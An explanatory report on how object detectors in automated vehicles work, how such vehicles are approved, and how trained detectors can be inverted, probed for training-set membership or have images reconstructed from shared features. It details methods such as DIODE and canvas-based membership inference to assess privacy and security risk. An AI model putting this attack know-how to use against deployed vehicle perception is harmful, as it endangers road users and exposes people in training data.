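# Model inversion and adversarial attacks on object detectors in safety-assessed vehicles

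## How a car's object detector works and how a car is approved

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes, each with an object class and a confidence score. Automated vehicles run detectors on their camera images to find cars, people and traffic signs, and the software that steers and brakes depends on the results. Some of these vehicles only assist a driver, while others have an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, such as on a certain kind of road.

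Researchers have found two broad ways to exploit such a network. In model inversion, an attacker uses the trained model to reconstruct images or features that resemble its training data, which can expose the people and places in the training images. In an adversarial attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes the detector miss an object, detect one that isn't there or give it the wrong class, which can endanger anyone on the road. Both attacks also matter legally, because in much of the world an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it.

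### One camera frame through a detector

A frame reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, about 1.2 million of them for a 640 by 640 pixel image with three colour values per pixel. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Many of the layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by learned weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the pattern it detects occurs.

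Engineers usually divide the stack into a backbone, a neck and a head. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025), a paper on the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, describes a backbone that extracts features ranging from shallow textures to deep semantics, a neck that combines features of different scales, and a head that makes the predictions. The detector in *Automatic Road Subsurface Distress Recognition from Ground Penetrating Radar Images* (2025) has this design, and its backbone produces feature maps at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's width and height. For a 640-by-640-pixel frame, those maps are grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20, with 8,400 positions in total. *TrackFlood* (2026), a paper on attacks that slow down a vehicle's perception, gives the same total for recent YOLO models.

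At every position, the head predicts a candidate box. Each box has four coordinates, an objectness score between 0 and 1 for the presence of any object, and a probability for each class (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*). The confidence score is objectness times class probability, so a box with objectness 0.9 and a pedestrian probability of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72. This does not mean there is a 72% chance of a pedestrian. Zouzou and colleagues warn that the score often over- or underestimates the real uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee.

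Detectors differ in how they generate candidates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) traces the main line of development. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to contain something and then classify each region. The proposals start from anchors, which are template boxes of fixed sizes and shapes, commonly nine per position, and the network predicts how far to shift and stretch each one. The original YOLO dropped the proposal stage and predicted boxes and classes in a single pass. It was somewhat less accurate on small objects, but it ran at 45 frames per second, against about 7 for two-stage detectors of the time, a considerable advantage in a moving car.

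The car cannot plan a route around 8,400 boxes, so the software next discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. This threshold matters for any attack. If it is set at 0.5, the software keeps the pedestrian's box, which scored 0.72. An attacker who lowers that score to 0.49 makes the software discard the box, even though the person in the image has hardly changed.

Several boxes usually survive around each real object, because neighbouring positions respond to the same object. The software recognises duplicates by how much they overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes measure 100 by 50 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share a strip of 80 by 50 pixels, so the intersection is 4,000. Each box has an area of 5,000, so the union is 5,000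 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

The usual way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression (NMS). The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the remaining boxes. In a face-detection example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), NMS reduces 60 raw detections to 2, one for each face. Some systems apply the confidence threshold after NMS instead of before. The IoU limit is a compromise, because the boxes around two people walking side by side can overlap as much as two boxes around one person. The two shifted boxes above count as duplicates at a limit of 0.3 and as separate objects at 0.7. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises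 fixed thresholds because they often suppress valid detections or leave false ones in place.

Several newer detectors do not use NMS. The YOLO release described in *YOLO26* (2025) learns to output one box per object, which also removes the hand-tuned IoU limit. *TrackFlood* lists the earlier YOLOv10 as a detector of the same kind. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, outputs a fixed set of 300 predictions per frame. Attackers can slow an older detector's NMS by flooding it with candidate boxes. *TrackFlood* shows that a detector without NMS takes the same time however many boxes pass the threshold, but the tracker then has to handle the extra load.

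The detector outputs a list of objects. In the driving detectors that *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* covers, each entry holds eleven numbers: the object's position in three dimensions, its length, width and height, its heading, its class, its score and its velocity in two directions. A tracker links the entries from frame to frame, and planning software uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) places this hand-over at the edge of the vision system, beyond which no component works from the image itself. In such a design, the planner has no data on an object missing from the list unless another sensor or an earlier frame supplies it.

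### Scoring a detector

Engineers score a detector by running it on test images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. A predicted box counts as a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a correct box exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive, and a real object with no matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

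Suppose the test images contain two pedestrians and the detector returns three pedestrian boxes. Going down the list from the highest score, precision and recall develop like this:

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | no (a shadow) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The usual convention assigns each level of recall the highest precision achieved at that level or any higher one. Here that precision is 1.00 for the first half of the recall axis and 0.67 for the second half, so the AP is about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all classes. If cars had an AP of 0.93, this two-class detector would have an mAP of 0.88.

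The IoU limit is part of the score's definition. mAP@50 uses a limit of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 is the average over ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted box, with an IoU of 0.67, passes at the four lowest limits and fails at the other six. IoU also doesn't show what kind of error occurred. The shifted box leaves a fifth of the object uncovered, which could matter more than a box being somewhat too large. Zouzou and colleagues therefore also require the predicted box to enclose the whole runway.

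A more basic limitation is that mAP measures a detector's performance on a particular set of test images. A detector that scores 0.88 on ordinary street scenes could score much lower on deliberately altered images.

### Training, gradients and stored statistics

A detector's behaviour comes from its weights, typically millions of numbers. Training sets these weights using a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are on labelled images. For a detector, the loss adds up errors in position, confidence and class. Gammelli and colleagues report that the original YOLO multiplied position errors by 5 and confidence errors in empty parts of the image by 0.5, so that placing boxes accurately counted for more than avoiding false detections in the background.

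The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. For every weight *w*, the computer works out the slope of the loss *L*: how much *L* would rise if *w* rose slightly. The collection of all these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope,

*w*(new) = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is the step size. A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48. The computer repeats this over many batches of images until the loss stops falling.

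The same calculation can be done with the weights fixed and the pixels as the adjustable numbers. The gradient then gives, for each pixel, how much the loss changes when that pixel is brightened slightly. An attacker who can compute this gradient can use it to change a photograph so that the detector errs, or to change random noise until it resembles something from the training set. Much of the research on both kinds of attack is about obtaining this gradient or a usable estimate of it.

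Batch normalisation layers store a further trace of the training data. They are a standard part of the convolution blocks in YOLO-type backbones, and their job is to keep feature values in a steady range. During training, such a layer takes each feature *x*, subtracts the mean *μ* of that feature over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation:

*x̂* = (*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*),

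with *ε* a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two learned numbers then rescale and shift the result. Meanwhile the layer keeps a running average of the means and variances, and once training ends it uses these fixed values for every new image. A layer with 256 features thus stores 256 means and 256 variances, which approximate the mean and variance of each feature over the training data. Nobody can read a face or a number plate off such figures. But they record which feature values were typical, and anyone who holds the model file in its original form holds them too. (Engineers often merge them into the neighbouring weights before installing a network in a product, after which they are no longer separately readable.)

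### Access, and the difference between safety and security

How much an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For attacks on a detector, the weights matter most because the attacker can use them to compute exact gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If those outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and observing how the scores change. If the outputs are only final labels, the search is harder, but NIST lists several methods that succeed. Gray-box cases fall between the two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box attacks assume a great deal of knowledge, but NIST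 says they are studied mainly because they test a system against the worst case.

*Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, separates malfunctions that occur in natural driving, which are a matter of safety, from those an adversary causes deliberately, which are a matter of security. As an example of the first kind, it cites a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which an automated vehicle hit an overturned truck on a highway, perhaps because the truck's white roof looked like an overexposed patch in the camera images. In the Centre's own demonstration of the second kind, a sticker on a stop sign caused a recognition system to classify it as an end-of-speed-limit sign.

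Safety and security risks have to be calculated differently. Safety engineers can multiply an estimate of how often a hard condition occurs by an estimate of how often the detector fails in it. A detector that fails at random on one frame in a million may be good enough. But an attacker who finds out what that frame contains can put it beside a road every day, and the one-in-a-million rate then no longer describes how often the detector fails. Large amounts of ordinary driving are therefore good evidence about safety but weak evidence about security.

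### Type approval and self-certification

Type approval requires an independent body to certify a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), each member state has an approval authority that certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the legal and technical requirements. The authority issues, refuses and withdraws certificates, and designates the technical services that carry out tests and inspections. Other member states recognise the result, as the Swedish Transport Agency's *What is a type approval?* explains. In Britain, the manufacturer must also have measures in place to keep later production up to the standard of the examined sample, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*. The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles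 against federal standards and must use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. NHTSA periodically tests some vehicles for compliance, can seek penalties of up to $27,168 per violation, and holds manufacturers responsible for safety defects even in equipment that no standard covers.

Neither type approval nor self-certification is built around certificates for neural networks. In the EU, a component receives its own approval only where a specific act expressly provides for it, so a detector is ordinarily assessed as part of a larger system or a whole vehicle. The term "safety component" also fits a detector poorly. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, point out that machinery law applies the term to parts a machine could run without, such as an emergency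 stop, whereas an automated car needs nearly all of its safety-relevant parts in order to drive. Calling a detector safety-assessed therefore means, in practice, that the system or vehicle around it passed an assessment, by a technical service under type approval or by the manufacturer under self-certification. The assessor may not have examined the weights or the training images, or tried to deceive the detector. The Joint Research Centre described the vehicle tests of 2022 as black-box, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to respond to the standard test dummies and still leave it unreliable with pedestrians in different clothing.

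## Reconstructing images from a trained detector

Researchers first demonstrated model inversion on systems much simpler than object detectors. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on models that return confidence values with their predictions. The researchers recovered a recognisable image of a person's face from a face recogniser, using only the person's name and access to the model. The attack uses gradient descent to adjust an image's pixels until the model's confidence in that name is high. They also found that returning only rounded confidence values could prevent this kind of attack with almost no loss of usefulness, because rounding hides the tiny changes in confidence that guide the search. Rounding doesn't stop an attacker who has the model's weights and can compute the unrounded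 values.

The term has since come to cover a wide range of results. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) defines model inversion as recovering as much private information about the training set as possible from a trained model and any prior knowledge the attacker has. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) distinguishes inversion attacks that aim to reconstruct actual training samples from those that craft a class representative, an image of what the model treats as typical of a class. The published inversions of object detectors produce something close to class representatives, arranged into scenes.

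Detectors are harder to invert than classifiers because the attacker has to guess more. An attacker inverting a classifier with 80 classes has 80 possible target labels. To invert a detector, the attacker must choose a list of boxes, each with a class, position, width and height, without knowing how long the list should be. Even on a coarse grid of 100 positions, with five widths and five heights, one object can appear in 80 × 100 × 25 = 200,000 ways and two objects in about 20 billion, though most of those arrangements would never occur in a photograph.

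### DIODE: from noise to a scene

Chawla, Yin and colleagues, in *Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (2021), introduced the method that most later work builds on or compares itself with. Its name is DIODE, for "DeepInversion for Object Detection", and it needs nothing except a trained detector *f*. It starts from an image *x* of pure random noise and an invented list *y* of boxes that the image should contain. With the detector's weights fixed, the computer then changes the pixels step by step to minimise

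L_detect(*f*(*x*), *y*) + R_prior(*x*) + R_BN(*x*).

The first term, L_detect, is the loss used to train the detector. If *y* contains a car in the lower left corner and the detector finds nothing there, this loss is high, and its gradient gives the pixel changes that would raise the car score. Minimising this term alone rarely produces anything a person would recognise as a car, because many pixel patterns raise the car score and a large share of them look like noise. These noise-like patterns are adversarial examples, and Chawla and colleagues added the other two terms to steer the optimisation away from them.

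R_prior penalises images that don't look like ordinary photographs. Its main part is the total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 has a total variation of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, while a row with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a total variation of 0.2. Minimising the total variation makes the image smooth. A second part, the sum of the squared pixel values, keeps those values from becoming extreme.

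R_BN uses the means and variances that batch normalisation layers keep from training. It comes from an earlier method for classifiers, DeepInversion, by Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*. The computer passes the current batch of generated images through the network, measures the mean and variance of every feature, and compares them with the stored values:

R_BN(*x*) = *α* · Σ ( ‖*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(stored)‖ + ‖*σ*²(*x*) − *σ*²(stored)‖ ),

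where the sum runs over the layers and *α* sets the weight of the term. Take a layer with a single feature, a stored mean of 0.8 and a stored variance of 0.25. Suppose that the noise images produce a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.0. The means differ by 0.7 and the variances by 0.75, so the layer contributes 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.45 before weighting. If later steps bring the mean to 0.7 and the variance to 0.30, the contribution falls to 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. In a real layer with hundreds of features, each pair of bars stands for the length of a whole vector of differences. Gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 in two features, for example, give 0.5.

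The stored statistics greatly improve the reconstructed images. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of each term on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a new classifier on inverted images alone. With only the classification loss, it reached 13.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Adding the smoothness prior raised accuracy to 30.0%, and adding the batch normalisation term as well raised it to 91.4%. The network they had inverted scored 95.4%.

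DIODE draws the target boxes at random, because writing them by hand for 120,000 images would be impractical. Every image gets one object. Its class is equally likely to be any that the detector can recognise, its centre can lie anywhere in the image, and its width and height each range from 10% to 75% of the image's. In a 416-by-416-pixel image, that allows widths from about 42 to 312 pixels.

While adjusting the pixels, DIODE also randomly alters the image with horizontal flips, small shifts, changes of brightness and contrast, and cutout, which blanks part of the picture. The object has to remain detectable through all of these alterations, which rules out many fragile patterns. Each alteration must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass through it to the pixels. Chawla and colleagues tested the finished images on a second, smaller detector that had played no part in making them.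 Its mAP on the invented boxes was 0.49 without the alterations, 0.70 with cutout alone, and 0.71 with all five.

One object per image is far too few to resemble real scenes. COCO, the collection of everyday photographs on which many public detectors are trained, averages 7.7 boxes per image. DIODE can add objects in two ways. The simpler is tiling, which places up to 25 single-object images side by side in one picture. The other uses a side effect of the batch normalisation term, which can make objects appear that were not among the targets. In an image whose target was a microwave, for example, the detector also began to find a cup and a bowl as the optimisation progressed. The optimisation would normally suppress these extra objects as errors, but DIODE can instead add the confident detections to the targets. Constantly changing targets made the images worse, so Chawla and colleagues ran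 this step once at low resolution and then kept the resulting list fixed.

### How much a second detector learns from the images

Chawla and colleagues tested the images through distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The teacher was a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO, with an mAP of 0.608 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The student had the same architecture and started from random weights. They varied only the source of the training images and always tested the student on real COCO photographs.

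| Images for training the student | Student's mAP |
|---|---|
| COCO, the teacher's own training images | 0.524 |
| ImageNet, photographs of similar objects | 0.466 |
| Inverted images, boxes from real COCO labels | 0.462 |
| Inverted images, extra detections kept as targets | 0.450 |
| Pascal VOC, photographs of similar objects | 0.443 |
| Inverted images, tiled | 0.435 |
| Inverted images, one object each | 0.418 |
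| BDD100k, real driving photographs | 0.313 |
| GTA5, street scenes from a video game | 0.285 |

The student reached only 0.524 even when trained on the original photographs, so some of the gap between it and the teacher comes from the distillation method. Training on the best images made without any labels gave 86% of that score.

Chawla and colleagues stress that their inverted images scored 0.450, against a best score of 0.313 from real images outside the teacher's domain. That comparison needs care when applied to cars. The out-of-domain images were driving scenes, and they did badly because the teacher had also learned to recognise objects such as wine glasses and giraffes. An attacker copying a car's detector already knows that it was trained on road scenes and can download BDD100k, which would then be in-domain. In the paper's experiments, in-domain photographs from ImageNet beat the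 inverted images, and those from Pascal VOC came close with fewer than a fifth as many pictures. Inversion is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know what the training data looked like.

### Inverting a detector trained on driving data

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only on networks with batch normalisation layers. *Beyond Classification* (Nayak, Keswani and colleagues, 2021) shows that inversion is possible without the statistics those layers store, so a manufacturer that merges the layers into the neighbouring weights may not prevent inversion. The paper inverts the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN and calls the results Multi-Object Impressions.

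Their method uses more elaborate rules to generate plausible targets. Each image gets between 1 and 20 objects. The range of sizes comes from the detector's anchors, which its designers chose to fit the objects they expected. The objects must also fit in the image together, so with *N* objects in a 600-by-600-pixel image, each can cover at most 360,000 / *N* pixels. For ten objects, the limit is 36,000 pixels each, roughly a square with sides of 190 pixels. Within the allowed range, the method draws each area from a power law with density *a* · *z*^(*a* − 1), where *z* runs from 0 for the smallest area to 1 for the largest and *a* = 20 / *N*. The mean of *z* is *a* / (*a* + 1). A lone object has *a* = 20 and a mean of 0.95, so it is nearly always large, while with twenty objects *a* = 1 and all allowed areas are equally likely. To limit overlap, the method redraws any box whose IoU with an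 existing box exceeds 0.1, up to a maximum number of tries.

The pixels start from photographs of textures, which the detector classifies as background with high confidence. The optimisation then lowers the ordinary detection loss together with a diversity term, which favours objects of the same class with different features. In an experiment with a half-size student, the detection loss alone gave an mAP of 40.8 out of 100. Adding flips and cutout raised it to 49.2, and adding the diversity term raised it to 55.5. Terms that made the pictures look smoother and more natural did not improve the score and lowered it in some runs.

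The main experiment used KITTI, a public benchmark of driving scenes. The teacher scored 73.3, and a student of the same size trained only on inverted images scored 64.2 on real ones. When Nayak and colleagues trained a detector directly on 15,000 inverted images and their invented boxes, with no teacher to imitate, it scored 57.8. They also ran tests with Cityscapes, a collection of real German street scenes, using fewer images. Training on Cityscapes alone gave 53.1, while a set of about the same size, split equally between Cityscapes and inverted images, gave 62.0. The inverted images therefore contained information about KITTI that Cityscapes did not. Adding inverted images to 10% of the real KITTI images raised the score from 60.1 to 66.2.

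The driving detector inverted here is a research model, and anyone can download its training images. No one seems to have published an inversion of a detector from a production vehicle. Such a detector would probably have more classes and a far larger and more varied training set than KITTI, but it is unclear how either difference would affect the quality of the inverted images.

### Compression without the original data

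These researchers wanted to make detectors small enough for cheap hardware, not to attack them, and they needed methods that worked without the training data, which was often unavailable for privacy reasons. One such method is quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Rounding the numbers reduces accuracy, and engineers recover part of the loss by fine-tuning the network on sample images. In zero-shot quantisation, these images are synthetic, and in many versions engineers make them by inverting the network they want to shrink. Progress in zero-shot quantisation is therefore often progress in model inversion too.

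Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Zero-shot Quantization-Aware Training for Object Detection*, improved the weakest part of the procedure, the invented boxes. Their adaptive label sampling begins like DIODE, with noise and one random box. At fixed intervals, the method runs the detector on the half-finished image, adds confident detections that don't overlap an existing target, and deletes targets that the detector no longer finds, always leaving at least one. The image and the list of targets gradually come to match. The method then discards the image and uses the list to generate a sharper one from fresh noise.

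Although every first box has a random class, the class frequencies in the final lists closely resemble those of COCO. The detector is more inclined to find common objects than rare ones in ambiguous pixels, and repeated detection makes this tendency visible in the lists. To test whether the lists are useful in practice, Li and colleagues quantised a small YOLOv5 detector to 6 bits. The detector reached an mAP of 32.7 with images generated from real COCO labels, 32.0 with images from the sampled lists, 28.2 with several randomly drawn boxes and 23.9 with tiling. (These scores average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are lower than DIODE's.) The method also extends to detectors with a transformer backbone. These have no batch normalisation statistics, so the method instead uses a measure of how similar the patches of an image are to one another.

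It is doubtful that this carries over fully to larger detectors. Li and colleagues' best-known results, in which synthetic images work about as well as the full training set, relied on real labels for the boxes. They tested the method without labels only on the small YOLOv5. *Zero-Shot Quantization for Object Detectors using Off-the-Shelf Generative Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the label-free version on larger models. At 8 bits, the small model did as well as with real labels, but the large YOLOv5 dropped from 45.7 to 30.4. The layouts that adaptive sampling recovers may be less complete than the match in class frequencies suggests.

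Lee and colleagues then stopped making images from the detector. Instead, they used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce 160,000 pictures from short prompts that named two random classes and asked for several of each. The detector labelled the pictures, and they selected 2,000 whose class frequencies matched those of the original training data. At 4 bits, where earlier synthetic images had failed badly, a large YOLO11 detector reached an mAP of 39.4. It reached 20.1 with images made by Li and colleagues' method, even with real labels.

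The selection step needs the original class frequencies, which Lee and colleagues estimate from the detector's weights. The last layer of a detector adds a fixed number, the bias, to the score of each class, and classes that were common in training tend to have higher biases. The method subtracts the lowest bias from all the biases and converts the differences into shares. If three classes had biases of −3, −4 and −6, the differences would be 3, 2 and 0, and the estimated shares would be 60%, 40% and, after a tiny correction, just above 0%. For COCO, the estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the true shares. However, one class accounts for about 30% of COCO's boxes and the rarest for 0.02%, and a single extreme value can dominate a correlation, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy for the rare classes. The method needs only the model file and requires no images or optimisation.

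*When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) uses the target classifier to guide an image generator. The resulting pictures matched the training data better than the generator's unguided output. Applying this to detectors could give an attacker much more realistic scenes than DIODE can.

### When the user is an attacker

An attacker, unlike an engineer compressing a detector they own or license, must first get the weights, because all the detector inversions described here compute gradients through the complete network. Nayak and colleagues left inversion using only queries to future work. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* concludes that withholding a network's first layer appears to be enough to stop the inversion attacks it considers. That defence suits a service that can keep part of a model on its own servers, but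 a car has to carry the whole network, so an attacker who extracts it also gets the first layer.

Reconstructing images takes modest compute once the weights are available. Li and colleagues generated 2,000 images in 160 minutes on eight consumer graphics cards. Yin and colleagues needed about 2,800 GPU-hours to generate 215,000 images from a classifier, but starting at low resolution cut that to 260 GPU-hours.

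An attacker may also judge success differently from an engineer. An engineer needs images that preserve accuracy, and their appearance hardly matters. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes inverted images as "dream-like" textures and reports that they were good enough to restore a classifier's accuracy after compression. Such images would also suit an attacker who wants to train a surrogate. An attacker looking for a trade secret might need only the class frequencies, which could indicate, for example, how many cyclists or foreign road signs a manufacturer had collected. But an attacker who wants to know who or what appeared in the training images needs faithful pictures, and there is much less evidence that inversion can produce them.

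### What the images reveal

Inversion recovers the appearance of classes. Chawla and colleagues point to ribs on umbrellas, wheels on cars and layers in burgers. Nayak and colleagues found horses' heads and cats' whiskers in images reconstructed from a detector trained on Pascal VOC. Inversion also recovers typical surroundings. DIODE placed a train on a track and a ship on reflective water, although the targets specified only the train and ship. But backgrounds tend to be crude. Yin and colleagues, working with classifiers, saw grass reduced to green and ocean to blue, and suggested that a trained network keeps mainly the features that help it tell classes apart.

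Nobody has shown that these methods can recover a particular training image from a detector. The researchers mainly judged their images by the accuracy of a detector trained on them, which can be high even if no image matches a real photograph. The objective gives no reason to expect a match either, because countless sets of images share the same batch normalisation statistics. A hundred batch normalisation layers with 256 features each would store about 51,000 numbers, while COCO's 117,000 training images contain some 60 billion colour values at the resolution DIODE used. The weights contain far more numbers than the stored statistics, and networks do sometimes memorise individual examples, but the way to look for memorisation is a test aimed at one image, such as membership inference.

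What a reconstructed image reveals depends just as much on what the class represents. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class is a portrait. A detector's pedestrian class covers all the pedestrians in its training data, so its typical image is a generic figure. The privacy risk that made model inversion famous is therefore much weaker for a standard driving detector. It would return if the detector had very narrow classes, or if a few images dominated a class, such as one for a rare vehicle that the recording cars had filmed only once or twice.

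Even for faces, inversion has often looked more successful than it was. Researchers usually count an attack on a face recogniser as a success when a second model, trained on the same people, recognises the reconstruction. By that measure, reported success rates for recent attacks exceed 90%. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) gave such second models reconstructions that did not look like the target person. In one setting, the second model accepted 89% of them as that person, compared with 0.9% of randomly chosen real faces. In another, it accepted 98% of the reconstructions and none of the real faces. They found consistently high rates of false success across 27 attack set-ups.

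Ho and colleagues trace the problem to adversarial examples. A failed reconstruction is an image that the model labels as the real person but a human sees as someone else. This matches the definition of a Type I adversarial example, an input that differs greatly from the original but gets the same output from the model. An optimiser produces both in the same way, by changing pixels to raise a score. Other models trained for the same task on the same data often mislabel such images too.

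This applies to DIODE, whose second detector was also trained on COCO, so the mAP of 0.71 may partly reflect patterns that only detectors recognise. The distillation results are more reliable because the students were tested on real photographs, but they measure what the students learned, not how faithful the reconstructed images were. Image generators can also fill in realistic faces, streets and number plates that were never in the detector's training set. An attacker who inverted a car's detector using a generator could therefore obtain a convincing street scene but be unable to tell, from the image alone, which details came from the car maker's data.

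## What a detector reveals about individual images

Inverting a detector's weights produces images that show what the detector has learned about cars or pedestrians in general. Two other attacks concern particular images. Membership inference means deciding whether an image was in a model's training set. Feature inversion reconstructs an input image from the intermediate values a network computed for it, so it can expose pictures that a car takes on the road even if nobody trains on them.

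### Was this image in the training set?

A trained model's predictions are usually slightly more confident on its training images than on new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that uses this difference. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data the attacker knows. An attack model then learns to tell from a shadow model's outputs whether an example was in that model's training data. The attack worked on classifiers from commercial services, including one trained on hospital records, where even a person's presence in the data is sensitive.

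Detectors don't fit this scheme directly. A classifier returns the same number of scores for every image, but a detector may return three boxes for one image and three hundred for another. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (Park and Kang, 2020) solves this by drawing the predictions as an image. Its canvas method starts with a black image of 300 by 300 pixels and draws a square of fixed size at the centre of each predicted box. The square's brightness depends on the box's confidence score *s*. Because scores of 0.9 and 0.9999 would look almost the same, the method uses −ln(1 − *s*), which gives 2.30 and 9.21. The attack model is an ordinary image classifier that takes these canvases as input.

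Park and Kang turned off duplicate-box removal and lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01, so that nearly all candidate boxes were drawn on the canvas. The boxes tend to lie close together on training images and scatter more on new ones.

On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the attack correctly identified whether an image was in the training set 71% of the time for SSD, a one-stage detector, and 67% for Faster R-CNN. (These figures average the success rates on training images and on new ones, so guessing would give 50%.) Overfitting made the attack much more successful. When Park and Kang trained SSD with hardly any random alteration of the images, its mAP was 92 on training images and 59 on new ones, and the attack's success rate rose to 90%. But the attack also had a 67% success rate against a text detector with only a small gap, which scored 91 on training images and 88 on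 new ones. On INRIA, a small set of pedestrian photographs, the success rate was 63%.

These rates are too low to identify training images in a large collection. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 street photographs, of which 100 were in the training set, with an attack that classifies 71% of each group correctly. It flags 71 of the training images and about 29,000 others, so only about one in 400 flagged images was in the training set. The attacker also needs shadow data that resembles the target's training data. An attack using shadow models trained on synthetic text was 54% accurate against a detector trained on Pascal VOC.

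Later work on detectors is sparse, but one result shows that an attacker may not need to see the boxes. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, trained a YOLOv3 detector on 2,000 photographs of people and measured only how long it took to process an image. A more confident detector passes more candidate boxes to non-maximum suppression, which then takes longer. The researchers tiled each image 25 times to magnify the effect. Processing time exceeded a chosen cut-off for 6.8% of training images and 2.9% of others. An attacker can learn almost nothing about one image from this difference, but would expect about 68 slow images in a set of 1,000 training images, compared with 29 in a set of 1,000 others. The attack is therefore better suited to testing a whole collection, such as all the pictures of one person. To calibrate it, the attacker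 needs some images that they know were in the training set and some that they know were not.

In *Membership Inference Test*, Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026) examined whether an auditor with access to a model's internal values could tell which images it was trained on. Their paper refers to object detection in places, but the models they tested were classifiers. For one trained on German traffic signs, their test reached an AUC of 0.853, meaning a random training image received a higher membership score than a random new image 85% of the time. The best earlier attack they compared reached 0.822. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on training images and 99.1% on new ones, which is further evidence that good performance on new images doesn't rule out a leak.

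Training a network on deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool may also make it reveal more about its training images. According to Gupta and Passerone, models trained this way are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, and the vulnerability grows with their robustness.

### From features back to a picture

A vehicle may send intermediate features elsewhere in two settings. In split computing, the car runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. In cooperative perception, vehicles share what they sense so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. *GLST* (2026) describes the usual design for cooperative perception. Each vehicle encodes its observations as a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid laid over the ground, and sends all or part of it. The receiving vehicle aligns the map with its own position, merges it with its own features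 and runs a detection head on the result. Features need much less bandwidth than raw sensor data, and they can seem private because they don't look like pictures.

An attacker can undo much of this encoding by collecting pairs of images *x* and features *f*, then training an inverse network *g* so that *g*(*f*) is as close as possible to *x*. The attacker does not need to know the original weights. A server operator who has only the later layers can train a substitute for the missing first layers and invert the substitute.

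Azizian and Bajić (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection*, recovered images from the features of a YOLOv5m detector split after its fifth layer. Facial details and number plates were still visible in these images. Splitting the network later would help, because each layer can only keep or lose information about the image. But the car would then have to do more of the computing, and because this detector branches after the fifth layer, the car would also have to send several sets of features.

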